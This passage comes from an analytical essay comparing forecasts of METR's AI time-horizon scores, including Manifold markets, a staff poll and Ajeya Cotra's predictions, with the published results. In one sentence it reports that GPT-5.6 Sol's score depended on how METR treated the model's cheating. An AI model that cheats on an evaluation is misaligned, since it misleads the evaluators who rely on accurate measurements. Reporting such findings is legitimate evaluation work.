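One trader called six to eight hours the obvious bet on current trends. The early odds imply a median of about 6.8 hours, 0.8 doublings below Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours. METR's original figure was 14.5 hours, but the correction didn't change the answer because both figures fall in the same range. A commenter on the later copy of the question, also on Manifold, pointed out that only the central estimate counted, so the upper end of METR's interval, 98 hours, didn't matter either.

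The Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave METR until 31 October. Its creator listed the doubling time that each threshold implied, starting from GPT-5. A time horizon of eight hours required a doubling every seven months, and 16 hours required one every 4.5 months.

In Manifold's earliest odds, traders gave a time horizon of 16 hours or more a 22% chance. The chance was 15% in a later set of odds and 21% in the last, when the implied median was about 12.6 hours. In May, METR published an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If that model counts, the traders' median was at least 0.3 doublings too low.

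The score still doesn't settle the question, because "at least 16 hours" could fall in the 16-to-24-hour range or the one above it. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so traders could dispute whether it was "released". If it doesn't count, the highest central estimate in METR's log at the start of September was Opus 4.6's 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of the 12-to-16-hour range.

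OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help show whether the forecasts were right, because METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating. METR released its new test suite on 20 November, three weeks after the deadline.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In late 2025, someone polled METR's staff on what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. Traders copied the results into Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. The 12 people who answered about 16 hours gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass that length, and the 10 who answered about 32 hours gave 29%. Interpolating between those two points gives a median of about 22 hours.

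The best published score at the time was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, so the staff expected about three doublings in just over a year. One reader objected that this was far above the trend.

Before Opus 4.6's score came out, the traders' odds had a median of just over 20 hours. The traders disagreed about the doubling time. One was using five months, which would take Opus 4.5's score to about 30 hours by the end of the year. Another remembered it as seven months, which would give about 18 hours.

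The staff's forecasts assumed that METR would still be publishing a comparable measure, and the staff put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60%. Multiplying that by their 68% gives a 41% chance of a published score above 16 hours. Traders put the chance at 71%, so they seem to have worried less about METR failing to publish.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for time horizons at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year over the long run, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's roughly five. She set her median higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

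Seven weeks later, Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Her reasons included Opus 4.6's 12-hour score, though she considered it very noisy. The suite also had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

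Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. She also questioned what such a number would mean, because people can usually split a month-long project into smaller tasks. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects by dividing them up, although she doubted this would fully work.

The best evidence so far comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal, relaying The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week (40 hours). That is at the top of Cotra's original 20th-to-80th percentile range and above both thresholds in the staff poll. Traders had given a 14% chance to a result above 40 hours.

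These comparisons are provisional because the figure is rounded and second-hand, it comes from a different test suite, and METR could still publish a higher score before the year ends.

Cotra's revised guess may turn out closer than GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon suggests. Astra came out in early September, and if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, the best model would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. But her guess was about what models could do, and METR may not have scored the year's last releases by then.

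The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about the 80% horizon in April and May 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a score of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was under way. The median was only 10% higher than that score, so it was close to a forecast that the record would not change, although panellists who answered before 8 May would not have known the score.

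Other forecasters predicted the rate of growth instead of the level. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 70% chance of a doubling time under 4.5 months, with a median of about 3.9. The 3.6 months reported in November is close to that median, though the market will be resolved using a fit to the scores available on 31 December.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, also works out to about 10x a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

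### Whether forecasts have been too low

The table lists the forecasts that gave a central estimate for the 50% horizon and can be compared with a single score. It uses METR's corrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and a provisional figure of 40 hours for the end of 2026.

| What was forecast | Forecaster | Reference class or method | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Greenblatt | not stated | 169 minutes | −0.3 |
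| Claude Opus 4.5 | StanislavKrym | ratio of Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 | 133 minutes | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Twitter followers | not stated | 7.9 hours | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | benchmark forecaster | eight models since o3, then judgement | 8.7 hours | +0.5 |
| Best by February 2026 | Manifold traders | recent trend | 6.8 hours | +0.8 |
| Best by end of 2026 | METR staff | not stated | 22 hours | +0.9 |
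| Best by end of 2026 | Manifold traders | doubling every five to seven months | 20 hours | +1.0 |
| Best by end of 2026 | Cotra, January | trend since 2019, raised slightly | 24 hours | +0.7 |
| Best by end of 2026 | Cotra, March | recent pace and long tasks solved | over 100 hours | −1.3 or beyond |

Seven of the nine forecasts were too low, but the forecasts are far from independent because they were checked against only four scores. Three of the nine were checked against Opus 4.6's score and four against GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5's score was below its forecast, and each of the other three scores was above most or all of its forecasts. If scores were equally likely to be above or below their forecasts, at least three of four would still be above 31% of the time.

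The misses that people remember are also a biased sample of forecasts. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the February results "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". No such report followed when traders correctly expected a doubling within seven months, or when β-redex correctly ruled out an eightfold rise. Cotra reviewed her forecast ten months early because Opus 4.6 had surprised her. A forecaster whose numbers are on track has less reason to review them early.

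Low scores also surprised people, though mostly a smaller group. In 2025, tdko's thread recorded disappointing results for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One commenter, Cole Wyeth, took them as support for his view that growth would soon level off. He had predicted that models would fall behind even the slow trend before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but he acknowledged that he might be proven wrong very soon. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 within two months.

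Several of these forecasts relied heavily on the latest results. Another reader extended the slow growth from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and predicted an eight-hour horizon in September 2026, seven months later than it happened. Cotra raised her forecast in March after a high score. Her forecast of 100 hours is about what METR's 89-day doubling time, the fastest of its January fits, would give by the end of the year.

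The results above all concern METR's scores. Naam compares similar forecasts, including extrapolations of METR's chart, with OpenAI's and Google's data on real research tasks and finds the forecasts far too high. Cotra's January forecast could therefore be too low for METR's suite but too high for the work the suite is meant to represent.

### Wrong trend, unlucky timing or noisy score

A forecast can miss because it assumed the wrong trend, because one release was unusually strong or awkwardly timed, or because METR's score was inaccurate. The forecasts for the end of 2026 missed mainly because they assumed the wrong trend. Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 50 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra came out 283 days later. A seven-month doubling time gives a score of about 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 29 hours.

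The slower trend misses 40 hours by 1.7 doublings. The faster one misses by 0.5, which is about the standard error of a single METR score. However, METR presumably used GPT-6 Astra's score to estimate the faster trend's 3.6-month doubling time, so some of the improvement is to be expected.

Timing mattered more for the February market, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 23 days before the cut-off. Until METR scored that model, GPT-5.2's horizon, which a trader on Manifold put at about 6.5 hours, fell in the range that traders had rated most likely. Traders had a reasonable view of the models available in January but gave too little weight to the chance of another large gain before the cut-off.

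Noise in the score could explain the whole forecasting error on Opus 4.6. The Twitter followers' forecast of 7.9 hours first appeared to be 0.9 doublings too low, because a software mistake by METR had inflated the score to 14.5 hours. Correcting the mistake reduced the error to 0.6 doublings. METR's estimate after adjusting for errors in the task lengths is 7 hours 38 minutes, which would make the forecast slightly too high.

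A lower score for Opus 4.6 would not support the slow trend, though, because it would imply faster growth afterward. Reaching GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in 210 days took a doubling every 88 days if Opus 4.6's real horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, and every 121 days if it was 12 hours. Growth would have been slower in both cases if the change of suite inflated GPT-6 Astra's score.
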